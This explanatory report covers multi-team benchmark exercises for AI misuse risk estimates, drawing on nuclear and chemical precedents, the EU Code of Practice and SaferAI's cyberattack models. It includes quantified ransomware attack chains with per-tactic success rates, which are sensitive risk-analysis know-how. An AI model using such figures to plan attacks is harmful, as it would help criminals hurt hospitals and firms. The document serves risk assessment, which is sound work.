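# Multi-team benchmark exercises for quantitative estimates of AI catastrophe risk

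## What is a multi-team benchmark exercise, and why run one on AI risk estimates?

In a multi-team benchmark exercise, several teams independently analyse the same case so that an organiser can compare their results. The method comes from industries where accidents are rare but severe. Nuclear and chemical risk analysts had independent teams analyse the same plant, then fixed parts of the analysis to find out which choices had made the results differ. AI now has a similar problem, because researchers and companies have begun to estimate the chance that people use AI models to do serious damage, or that humans lose control of such models, and there is little evidence on how much those estimates depend on who produces them.

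A benchmark exercise tests the methods and assumptions of the people who estimate the risk. It differs from a capability benchmark, which is what "benchmark" on its own usually means in AI research. A capability benchmark, such as Cybench, a collection of cybersecurity tasks, is a set of test tasks on which researchers score an AI model.

### How two teams reach different numbers

In its simplest form, a quantitative risk estimate is a product:

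expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

If criminals make 200 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $2 million, the expected harm is $20 million a year. For complicated systems such as reactors, analysts call this kind of calculation probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), or probabilistic safety assessment. They model the event chains that lead to accidents to estimate how often accidents happen and how bad they are. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply the same multiplication to AI. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, and they break down the chance of success by the tactics an attack needs.

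Suppose two competent teams receive the same short brief, in which criminals use an AI model to run ransomware attacks on hospitals, locking the computers and demanding payment. The brief is a threat model, which describes who causes the harm, by which steps, and against which target, but it leaves a great deal open. The figures below are invented.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | established gangs | newcomers who need the AI model's help |
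| Attempts per year | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success | 5%, one rate from past incidents | 3%, from four steps at 40%, 50%, 50% and 30% |
| Harm per success | $2 million (ransom and repairs) | $10 million (also cancelled care) |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $300 million |

Neither team has made a mistake. They chose different scenarios, which are specific sequences of events within the threat model. They chose different risk models, the structures that link a scenario's steps to a probability and a size of harm. Team A used a single success rate, and Team B used a chain of four steps. The teams also used different parameters, the numbers a risk model needs.

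The two teams' answers differ by a factor of 15. To find out why, an organiser could tell both teams to assume, as Team B does, that newcomers make 1,000 attempts. Team A's figure rises to $100 million and the gap shrinks to a factor of 3. The organiser then has both teams use the four-step chain and its numbers, which give a success rate of 3%. Team A's figure drops to $60 million and the gap widens to a factor of 5, because Team A's higher success rate had partly offset its lower estimate of harm. Once both teams count the same kinds of harm, the gap closes. Fixing one choice at a time can therefore locate a disagreement, even though the gap may not shrink at every stage.

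Two teams that agree on every input can still get different risk estimates if they structure their models differently. Suppose half the attackers are skilled and pass each of four steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. Averaged over all attackers, each step succeeds half the time, so a team that multiplies the four averages gets about 6%. A team that models the two groups separately gets about 33%, roughly five times higher, because an attacker who passes the first step is probably skilled and will probably pass the rest. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook these dependencies between events.

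Spread is the usual word for the difference between teams' estimates. Two common measures of it are the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest and the standard deviation of the estimates' base-10 logarithms, which treats "ten times higher" and "ten times lower" as equally far away. If four teams answer $20 million, $60 million, $100 million and $300 million, the ratio is 15 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, which means a typical team is roughly a factor of three from the middle. The ratio depends only on the two most extreme teams, so one eccentric team can make it very large.

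Serious estimates are also usually distributions, not single figures. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each parameter, then draw thousands of random combinations (a Monte Carlo simulation) to get a range of outcomes for the overall risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to cyberattacks. For one ransomware scenario, the distribution based on human experts' estimates had such a heavy tail that its mean was above the 75th percentile. Two teams with identical analyses of that scenario would therefore publish very different headline numbers if one reported the mean and the other the median.

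### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Disagreement of this kind has practical consequences when developers are subject to a risk threshold, a level of estimated risk above which they must add safeguards or stop. Aviation has had a risk threshold for decades. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

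AI companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds instead, which are levels of measured AI ability above which safeguards or a halt are required. The difference shows in the scores that SaferAI, the organisation behind Murray and colleagues' method, gave five developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the scores in July 2025. For defining thresholds for risk indicators at least in words, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got 90%, while Meta and xAI each got 50%. For stating the risk they would tolerate as a quantified severity times a quantified probability, xAI got 50% and the other four got zero.

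The preference is reasonable because a company needs only a test result to apply a capability threshold. Two laboratories that run the same tasks on the same model under the same conditions should get about the same score, and if they don't, they can compare code and settings. The score still depends partly on the team, because it varies with how hard the testers work to draw out the model's abilities. A risk estimate also requires judgments about who attacks, how often, against what defences and at what cost. In the hospital example, the AI model would pass a limit of $100 million a year under Team A's estimate and fail it under Team B's.

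The argument against relying on capability thresholds is that a test score does not measure harm. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output, and Murray and colleagues add that capability-based analysis often misses attackers' behaviour and the precise path to harm. Whoever sets a threshold at a particular score must also believe that the danger becomes unacceptable around there, and that belief is an unwritten risk estimate. A capability threshold therefore still depends on the analyst's judgment, but at an earlier stage, where outsiders have more trouble seeing it.

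In aviation, analysts can eventually use accident records to correct a bad risk estimate. Murray and colleagues note a shortage of data on harm directly traceable to AI systems, with a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on the estimate. With so few outcomes to check against so far, comparing estimates from independent teams is one of the few tests available. It measures whether analysts agree, but they could agree and still be wrong.

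### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one voluntary way to meet them. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who chaired the drafting say they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

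Companies that sign must cover four named risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk they identify, Measure 2.2 commits them to develop scenarios that are "appropriate" in number and level of detail. Measure 3.3 commits them to use those scenarios to model the risk, with methods that are at least state of the art. Under Measure 3.4 they must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

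Signatories must estimate risk, but they don't have to produce a number. They may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate" or "critical", as a cell in a matrix ("unlikely" by "high"), as a probability distribution, or as a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. If one company reports "moderate" and another reports a distribution, both comply, but nobody can calculate the spread between their estimates.

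The decision on whether a risk is acceptable also relies on capabilities. Under Measure 4.1, signatories define risk tiers by what the model can do, and may add risk estimates. They must also leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in the assessment, and the measure gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example of what to consider. A measured spread between teams' estimates would be an obvious input for that margin, though Measure 4.1 does not mention one.

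The largest gap is in reproducibility. Signatories must make their model evaluations (the tests run on the AI model) reproducible, and in most cases they must also bring in independent external evaluators to run their own tests. The glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent evaluation results from the same data, code and conditions. Measures 3.3 and 3.4, on modelling and estimating the risk, do not require reproducibility, a second team, a common scenario or a common unit of harm.

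The glossary gives a precise description of one type of attacker, non-state outsiders trying to steal a model's parameters (the trained values that make up the model). It describes them as roughly equal to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. Teams in a benchmark exercise would need a similarly exact description to all analyse the same misuse scenario, but for misuse, Measure 2.2 lets each company choose how to describe the attacker.

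Before they place a model on the market, signatories must send the Commission's AI Office the results of their modelling, their estimates and the justification for them. The AI Office is therefore likely to receive several companies' estimates for the same four risks, built on scenarios that nobody has aligned. Its enforcement powers over these providers date from 2 August 2026, and it issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The safety requests covered model safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, but Mondaq's account does not mention risk estimates. Monitoring could still improve the estimates, perhaps by narrowing the range of a parameter such as attempts per year. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*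 reports that the AI Office and signatories met in July and discussed how information on real-world use could support risk assessments.

### Has anyone run one for AI?

No one appears to have run a multi-team benchmark exercise on an AI threat model. A search in late 2026 of preprints posted since June 2025 found neither an exercise nor a proposal for one. The finding is provisional because the search did not cover the wider web, older papers or work that companies and government institutes keep private.

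Some published work comes close. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) is a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. One rater first scored the severity of the threats, and eight independent participants from universities and industry then applied the same scoring rules to 25 of them. The participants filled in 21 factors per threat without seeing a total, and the researchers calculated the scores, so any disagreement had to come from judgements about the factors rather than arithmetic. Of the participants' 120 ratings, 111 fell in the original severity band. This agreement is impressive, but the participants could not choose the threats, the system design or the scoring rules, and those choices caused most of the disagreement in the hospital example. The bands also rank severity without giving a probability of harm.

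*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* makes a different kind of comparison, between estimates from human experts and estimates from language models playing the part of experts, for a scenario of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Both groups used the same risk model, which the researchers had built, so the comparison can show how the groups' estimates differ but not how the results would change if another team built the model. The researchers call their results illustrative and warn against reading them as forecasts.

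A third paper, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), addresses the scenario. It warns that two laboratories may seem to measure the same risk while making different assumptions about the attacker. It proposes a shared vocabulary for describing attackers, which would let each laboratory keep its own threat model while making the disagreement visible. That would help a benchmark exercise, but the proposal does not involve estimating risk.

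Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the output with thresholds set in advance. But an auditor starts from the developer's scenarios and model structure and looks for faults in them. Team B might well have found every step of Team A's $20 million estimate defensible and approved it, without producing its own estimate of $300 million.

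## How did nuclear and chemical exercises isolate the sources of disagreement?

The organiser in the hospital example fixed one choice at a time. In the 1980s the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research organisation, began doing the same with real teams and real plants.

In the staged design, each team first analyses the same plant using its own methods, assumptions and data. The organiser then gives every team the same model but lets each choose its own parameter values. Finally, every team gets the same parameter values as well. The organiser measures the spread of the estimates after each stage. If the spread shrinks sharply once the teams share a model, differences between their models caused most of the disagreement. If it shrinks only once they also share parameter values, the cause was their different parameter values. Any spread that remains usually comes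 from mistakes or from teams reading the same instructions differently.

When the causes of disagreement are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up, so an organiser can calculate each cause's share of the total. In an invented example, the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithms of the teams' estimates is 1.0 when they work freely, 0.6 with a common model and 0.2 when they also share data. The variances are 1.00, 0.36 and 0.04, so the choice of model accounts for 64% of the original variance, data for 32%, and 4% remains unexplained. This method breaks down if the causes are related. In the hospital example, Team A's higher success rate partly offset its lower estimate of harm, and in such cases the percentages depend on which choice the organiser fixes first.

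Most of the models in these exercises were fault trees. A fault tree traces an unwanted event, such as a safety signal that never arrives, back through AND gates (every cause below must occur) and OR gates (any one is enough) to basic failures whose probabilities analysts can estimate. When these failures are independent and unlikely, analysts multiply their probabilities at AND gates and add them at OR gates to estimate the chance of the unwanted event.

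Tyrväinen and Porthin (2018), in *Probabilistic risk model of digital reactor protection system*, work through a small one. They want the chance that a communication link in a reactor's protection system is broken, without anyone knowing, at the moment the reactor needs it. The link fails at a rate of five per million hours. A daily automatic test catches 80% of failures, and the other 20% stay hidden until a full test every six months. The tree has three branches under an OR gate:

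- Failures that only the six-monthly test can find occur once per million hours and stay hidden for 2,190 hours on average, which gives 0.00219.
- Failures that the daily test finds occur four times per million hours and stay hidden for 12 hours on average, which gives 0.00005.
- The daily test equipment has itself broken AND the link has failed, which gives another 0.00005.

The total is 0.00229. Forgetting the third branch would lower a team's answer by only about 2%, but assuming that the daily test catches 90% of failures would make it almost half as large. An organiser therefore can't tell which differences between two fault trees matter just by comparing them, and has to change one thing at a time and recalculate.

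### The Joint Research Centre's nuclear exercises

*Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four nuclear exercises that the Joint Research Centre ran. They covered the reliability of safety systems, failures with a common cause, human error, and the sequences of events that follow an initial fault.

The Joint Research Centre's *1987 Programme Progress Report Industrial Hazards* (1988) states that different assumptions, subjective judgement and unstated procedures in modelling contributed significantly to the spread of results in both the systems exercise and the common-cause exercise. The finding is more worrying because analysts had thought of fault trees as a settled technique. The systems exercise should be the best numerical illustration of the staged design, but a search of openly readable sources found no figures for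 its spread before or after the organisers fixed the fault tree and the data.

A common cause failure happens when one flaw disables several backup components at once. Suppose a plant has two pumps and each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If one failure in ten comes from a shared flaw that stops both, they fail together about one time in 1,000, and the second pump adds far less protection than it seemed to. Skilled attackers who pass every step of an attack create the same difficulty in an AI risk model. In *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), ten teams analysed the same problems about the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. The search found no figures for the spread between teams in this exercise either.

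The human-factors exercise is the most fully documented in open sources. Poucet (1988) reports in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability in the human factors reliability benchmark exercise* that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part. The teams came from industry, electricity utilities, licensing organisations and research institutes. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008) reviewed the exercise for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*.

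One of its two tasks concerned routine tests on the feedwater systems of a German reactor. The teams had to estimate how likely staff were to make a mistake while following the written procedure. Every team received the same system descriptions, procedures and video of the work, and the answers to other teams' questions.

In the first stage the teams worked freely, and the organisers could barely compare the results. The teams had broken the job into different steps or concentrated on different parts of it, so their numbers described different events and the organisers could not usefully measure the spread between them.

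For the second stage, the organisers removed differences in assumptions and limited the analysis to two errors, staff failing to notice a faulty check valve and staff leaving venting valves open after the test. They also told the teams to use two methods, THERP and SLIM. THERP relies on published tables of error rates, while SLIM has judges weigh the factors that affect performance and converts their ratings into a probability. The estimates were still far apart. Teams disagreed about what the event included, how finely to divide it, which actions were necessary and how likely staff were to catch their own mistakes.

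In the third stage the organisers defined a single error precisely and gave the teams every step of the analysis except the final number. The spread narrowed but remained considerable. The teams had used different THERP tables, and teams that used the same table often chose different entries from it. Boring and colleagues report that, even without the modelling differences, the estimates in many cases differed by several orders of magnitude.

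The remaining spread is striking because the organisers had fixed almost everything they could reasonably be expected to fix. Some of it may come from the exercise itself. Nobody documented how experienced each team was with SLIM, and having to use an unfamiliar method could have added disagreement. Agreement between the two methods is also weak evidence, because some teams had used THERP values to calibrate SLIM.

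In the other task, teams estimated how likely operators were to diagnose a problem and respond correctly after the plant lost its outside power supply. The operators had 40 minutes before the water in the steam generators fell to a critical level. The organisers did not restrict the models or methods for this task, and the estimates again differed considerably. Because the task had no later stages, the exercise could not show how much of the disagreement came from the models and how much from the numbers.

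The fourth exercise, on event sequences, combined these elements. One participant, SRD, planned to reuse techniques from the common-cause and human-factors exercises, according to its entry on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

### ASSURANCE and the ammonia plants

A team has to decide which accidents to consider before it can estimate the risk of a chemical plant. The Joint Research Centre first tested this step on an ammonia storage facility with a sea terminal, an undersea pipeline and a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tons. Eleven teams each carried out a full risk analysis, and the organisers then gave them partial exercises to trace where the differences came from.

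Most of these teams identified hazards by working systematically through the process and asking what could go wrong. Four teams instead listed every plausible break in a pipe or component. Boring and colleagues say that the two approaches produced quite different results, and that teams using the same approach also differed. Many of the differences came from the input data. Failure frequencies calculated with fault trees differed considerably from those taken from historical databanks.

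ASSURANCE, a later European project on another ammonia storage plant, went further by dividing the work into hazard identification, accident frequencies, consequences and overall risk, and comparing the teams' results at each step (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*). The final risk alone doesn't show whether two teams disagree about how often a tank bursts or how far the gas travels.

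No two teams identified hazards in exactly the same way. All found the accidents that everyone regarded as most severe, but each team's list contained some scenarios that other lists lacked. The teams also used terms such as "catastrophic event" and "likely event" differently, as Boring and colleagues note, so some of the disagreement may have been about words. To compare the next steps, the participants agreed on 11 reference scenarios, including the complete rupture of an 8-inch import pipeline, a loading arm coming loose from a ship, and the catastrophic rupture of a pressurised tank. Teams could still add their own.

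Using agreed scenarios did not make the risk estimates converge. Each team drew a line on the map where a person outdoors and unprotected all year would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by an accident at the plant. The widest line was roughly 2 kilometres across, and the narrowest was much closer to the plant. Lauridsen and colleagues mention three easily identified causes of the disagreement. Teams still misunderstood parts of the plant data or scenarios, used different failure probabilities, and made different assumptions about how long a leak would last.

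Six teams estimated something that sounds simple, how often a pressurised ammonia tank would rupture, and some of their answers differed by more than a factor of ten. The organisers found that the teams had used different data sources, taken different figures from the same source, and interpreted the plant data differently. The differences in figures taken from one source closely resemble what happened with the THERP tables.

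The teams also disagreed about consequences. They calculated how much ammonia would escape, whether it would form a pool, how quickly the pool would evaporate and how the cloud would spread. They disagreed partly because the scenarios were ambiguous and their physical models differed, and partly because some analysts chose to be more cautious than others, a difference that is hard to remove with better data.

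The organisers wanted to separate three kinds of uncertainty in the frequency estimates. Parameter uncertainty comes from using different numbers for the same event, modelling uncertainty from using different kinds of model, and completeness uncertainty from including different events in the model. Measuring modelling uncertainty on its own would have required every team to put the same inputs into its own model. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that this was impossible because the teams' sets of events overlapped only partly.

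In a simplified case, one team takes the frequency of tank ruptures from a databank, while another calculates it with a fault tree built from separate figures for corrosion, overfilling and a stuck relief valve. Neither team can use the other's inputs. Giving them the same inputs would mean giving them the same model, which would remove the difference that the organisers were trying to measure. The organisers therefore described modelling and completeness uncertainty in words and did not try to quantify each separately.

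A staged exercise that gives every team a common model can still show how much of the spread comes from model structure as a whole. It can't show how much of that comes from the kind of model and how much from the events in it.

### DIGMAP: six models of one digital plant

Participants in DIGMAP, which ran from 2017 to 2021, shared most of their inputs. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency organised the exercise because there was no agreed way to model digital control systems in nuclear PRA. Eight organisations took part, and six of them built models (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023, *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C*).

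The plant was a fictitious boiling water reactor, which the participants simplified heavily except for the digital protection system that detects trouble and triggers the emergency systems. That system had four divisions, each containing the same two subsystems. The teams analysed a single accident, in which the reactor loses its main supply of feedwater. They all received the same plant layout, the same made-up failure data and the same event tree, a diagram that branches according to which safety systems work. They also shared one model of the pumps and valves, so that only their models of the digital system could differ.

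Even so, the first comparison showed what Porthin and colleagues call "extreme variability", mainly because the teams had different ideas about which identical components might fail together. One analyst might treat every processor as a single group, while another might separate processors that do different jobs. The participants agreed on a cautious common definition, because otherwise this choice would have hidden the other sources of disagreement. Porthin and colleagues don't give a figure for the spread before the agreement, so it's impossible to say how much the agreement reduced it.

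The table below shows the results after this agreement. A basic event is an individual failure at the bottom of a fault tree. The third column gives the chance that the emergency shutdown signal fails when it is needed.

| Organisation | Basic events in the model | Shutdown signal failures per 10,000 demands | Core damage events per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDF (France) | 64 | 2.50 | 63.3 |
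| VTT (Finland) | 72 | 2.37 | 63.2 |
| GRS (Germany) | 460 | 3.21 | 66.8 |
| KAERI (South Korea) | 2,664 | 2.38 | 62.8 |
| NRG (Netherlands) | 5,546 | 5.40 | 77.8 |
| ÚJV (Czech Republic) | 5,857 | 4.50 | 73.0 |

The highest estimate of the signal failure was 2.3 times the lowest. For core damage the ratio was only 1.24, mainly because much of that risk came from the pumps and valves, which the teams had modelled jointly. Comparing only the core damage figures would have understated how much the teams disagreed about the signal, which each had modelled separately.

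The two largest models, NRG's and ÚJV's, gave the highest estimates because of a software shortcut, not because of their detail. The protection system has 16 identical modules that read sensor measurements, and more than 65,000 combinations of them could fail together. No PRA software could handle all of these combinations, so NRG and ÚJV treated any shared failure of four or more modules as a failure of all 16, although most such failures would not disable the system. This made the modules' contribution to risk about ten times larger than in the other models. KAERI's model was also very detailed, but with a different shortcut it gave almost the same result as EDF's model, which had 64 basic events.

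Other differences arose because the teams interpreted the same reference document differently. Five teams applied its software failure probability to each software module, but ÚJV took it as the total for all the modules and divided it between them. This lowered ÚJV's estimate and partly offset the effect of its hardware shortcut. Most teams also assumed that a software fault would almost always affect every copy at once, while GRS assumed that this was much less likely.

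The comparison also exposed plain mistakes. The participants used VTT's results as a reference and looked for an explanation whenever another team's figure for a particular failure differed by more than a factor of two. They found and corrected errors such as reliability data read in the wrong unit. Porthin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing independent models as a form of quality control. The participants could not have found these errors from the final totals alone, and they could match up the parts of their models only because they had agreed on common names for the events.

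In another test, especially relevant to AI, the teams reran their models on the assumption that the two subsystems were completely independent. In the main results, every team had assumed that a single flaw could disable both. With the new assumption, the probability that the shutdown signal would fail dropped by a factor of roughly a thousand, and the six estimates of core damage fell within half a percent of each other. The original shared assumption had affected the probability of signal failure far more than any difference between the teams, but the spread of their estimates did not reveal this.

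### Which design rules hold up?

None of these sources discusses AI, so the recommendations here are inferred from how the exercises went. The best-supported one is to start with a stage in which teams work freely. If the ASSURANCE organisers had handed out 11 scenarios on the first day, they would have saved time but would not have learned what individual teams would leave out. The weakness of this stage, as the human-factors exercise shows, is that teams may estimate different quantities. A sensible compromise is to let teams choose their own scenarios but require them all to estimate one or two quantities that the organiser has defined in advance. Those shared estimates would keep the results comparable without limiting the rest of the analysis.

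Organisers should collect intermediate results in a common format, under common names, and define each parameter much more exactly than seems necessary. In an AI exercise, "a 5% chance of success" might mean 5% per attempt, per attacker or per campaign, so teams that all use 5% could still get different answers. A good definition would state the event, the unit and the period. Organisers should also ask which figure in a source a team used and why, since citing the same source did not guarantee the same number in any of these cases.

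Teams should report ranges as well as single estimates. The human-factors exercise compared only single figures, and Boring and colleagues point out that some apparently conflicting results might have fallen within each other's uncertainty bounds. They also recommend using teams with roughly equal expertise and giving the same method to more than one team. If only one team uses a method, nobody can tell whether an unusual result comes from the method or the team. This would be a problem for AI, where several risk models have few users other than their developers.

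Deciding how much the teams should be allowed to talk is harder. ASSURANCE treated teams equally by allowing one plant visit and passing all questions through the coordinators, but Lauridsen and colleagues suspect that this gave misunderstandings about the plant an unusually large effect. DIGMAP's participants met repeatedly, refined the case together and had some contact while building their models, which made the case clearer but the models less independent. For AI, I expect it would be best for teams to meet about the brief but not discuss their estimates until every team has submitted its first answer.

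These cases suggest that more detail does not necessarily produce better or more consistent estimates. DIGMAP's smallest model agreed with one of its largest. In the human-factors exercise, the most finely divided analyses tended to miss the most important errors. Organisers can let teams choose their level of detail, as long as every team can break its answer down into the agreed intermediate results.

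A cheaper design would have experts review one existing analysis, much like the audits that Touzet and colleagues propose for AI. The Joint Research Centre tried this in its BEQUAR exercise, where experts from nine countries reviewed the scenarios, frequencies and consequences in a finished analysis of a chemical plant. The organisers could see how the reviewers' changes affected the calculated risk. But every reviewer began with the same list of scenarios and the same structure, both major sources of disagreement when teams started from nothing. Organisers can also test one technique in isolation, as Cojazzi, Fogli and colleagues did in *Benchmark exercise on expert judgment techniques in PSA Level 2*.

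The most doubtful rule is that organisers should keep fixing choices until the spread becomes small, because they can always make teams agree by telling them what to assume. DIGMAP's participants say that the right assumptions remain an open question. It would be better to run any contested assumption both ways and report both results, as they did with the two subsystems. The chemical and human-factors exercises had no real outcomes to compare with the estimates, although the NRC later reported on a study that compared human-error predictions with how crews performed in a simulator.

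## Which AI risk models could teams be given?

An exercise like these on AI needs a threat model that several teams can analyse from the same description, with enough evidence that they are not purely guessing its parameters. A published analysis of the same case would also help, because the teams' answers could be compared with it. The cyberattack models that SaferAI released in December 2025 come closest to meeting these needs. The main alternatives are a general framework for assessing AI systems, estimates of AI-enabled biological attacks, and models of humans losing control of AI. None of this work, including SaferAI's, was designed for a benchmark exercise, so the judgements here about which would suit one go beyond what the sources propose.

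### SaferAI's method and its nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues build a risk model in six steps:

1. **Define scenarios.** Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In cybersecurity their categories allow 560 combinations, from which they keep a small set that is plausible, has mostly happened before and gives AI a chance to make a difference.
2. **Break each scenario into parameters.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds and the harm per success.
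3. **Estimate the baseline.** This is the risk when attackers get no real help from AI. It comes from historical rates and incident reports, and an expert reviews it.
4. **Choose risk indicators.** These are measurements of an AI model that could tell experts something about a parameter. The researchers use capability benchmarks because they are cheap and anyone can rerun them on new models.
5. **Map indicators to parameters.** Experts estimate each parameter for AI models at several levels of ability.
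6. **Aggregate.** A simulation combines the estimates into a distribution of total risk.

Step 2 involves a trade-off that would matter in a benchmark exercise. Small steps are easier to estimate and show where AI helps most. But if experts imagine different ways of carrying out each step, their combined numbers may not describe any attack that could really happen.

The evidence for the expert review in step 3 is encouraging but limited. The researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that a good reviewer can spot a bad number, but not that he would have reached the original numbers himself.

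*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios. It grades attackers from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable state units), using a scale from the research organisation RAND. OC3 is close to the ten-person team in the EU Code's glossary.

| | Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing, then changing the details on a real invoice |
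| 2 | OC2 | Small organisations with valuable data | Bought passwords, data theft and extortion |
| 3 | OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals |
| 4 | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Flooding a service with traffic |
| 5 | OC3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware |
| 6 | OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware |
| 7 | OC4 | Regional electricity company | Sabotage causing local power cuts |
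| 8 | OC4 | Multi-state electricity company | Sabotage cutting power to about a million customers |
| 9 | OC5 | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself |

Scenarios 5 and 6 form a pair, as do 7 and 8, to test whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger targets.

### From attack steps to a distribution

The researchers divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives called tactics. They include a tactic in a model only if failing at it would stop the attack. They split some tactics further into techniques, which combine in one of three ways. With AND, the attacker needs every technique, so the probabilities multiply. With OR, any one is enough and the attacker can try them all, so two independent techniques with chances of 40% and 50% give a 70% chance of success. With CHOICE,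 any one is enough but the attacker can try only one.

The researchers considered attack trees, the closest cybersecurity equivalent of fault trees, but rejected them because a tree must describe a specific computer network, and data on specific networks is scarce. Another team could reasonably prefer a tree for a typical hospital or factory, accepting weaker data to show more clearly how the steps of an attack depend on each other.

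Each scenario becomes a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the harm and the chance of success at each tactic all depend on the AI model's capability benchmark score. Experts estimate each tactic's chance of success assuming the previous one worked, so multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

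The scores come from two capability benchmarks. Cybench uses tasks from hacking contests and ranks their difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people reported for a reward. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks and asked a security expert to check part of the ranking.

Experts then estimate what each parameter would be if a given task were the hardest that the attackers' AI model could reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. They assume the model also solves everything easier. For each estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Each expert gives 50 estimates, covering ten parameters at five difficulty levels. This is after the researchers left out any step with a baseline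 chance of at least 85%. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who took part covered only scenario 5. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used language models playing the part of experts.

The simulation first turns each answer into a distribution. For quantities such as attempts per year it uses a PERT distribution, whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If an expert's answers imply values of 50, 200 and 600, the mean is about 242, which is above the most likely value because the highest value is further from it than the lowest. Each Monte Carlo draw then takes every parameter from a single expert, picked at random, so a pessimist's high numbers stay together. Mixing experts within a draw would often cancel high answers against low ones and make the total look more certain than it is.

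### The worked example: ransomware against small firms

The researchers publish the full baseline for scenario 5. The attackers are affiliates, groups that use ransomware supplied by a larger criminal operation and share the ransom with it. The targets have 75 to 250 employees and $10–50 million in revenue.

To estimate the number of attackers, the researchers start with an assumed 700 affiliates worldwide, of which about 200 are groups of ten people. They estimate that 40% of these groups target firms of this size, that 40% of those both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of those break in through flaws in internet-facing software. This leaves about 10 groups, with a range of 1 to 40.

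They estimated the number of attempts per group per year in three ways: 150 from staff time, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep a group motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, because they gave more weight to staff time.

They set reconnaissance and the gathering of tools at 100%, and left out three tactics that were optional or that other steps already covered. That leaves nine uncertain steps:

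| Tactic | What the attackers must do | Most likely chance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | Run their own software | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | Find the important systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | Gather valuable files | 90% | 75–95% |
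| Command and control | Stay in contact with their software | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | Send the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | Encrypt the victim's systems | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplied together, the most likely values give a 6.4% chance of success. The harm per success is about $815,000, made up of $650,000 in recovery costs and an average ransom of $165,000 (30% of victims pay, and those who do pay about $550,000). The researchers round this to $0.8 million and multiply everything:

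10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

### How much uplift does the paper find?

The researchers considered two levels of AI, one matching the best published results in October 2025 and the other a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in both capability benchmarks. In scenario 5, the language models' most likely values rose modestly at most steps. The number of groups rose from 10 to 12 and then 18, attempts from 200 to 215 and then 250, and the chance of initial access from 60% to 66% and then 77%.

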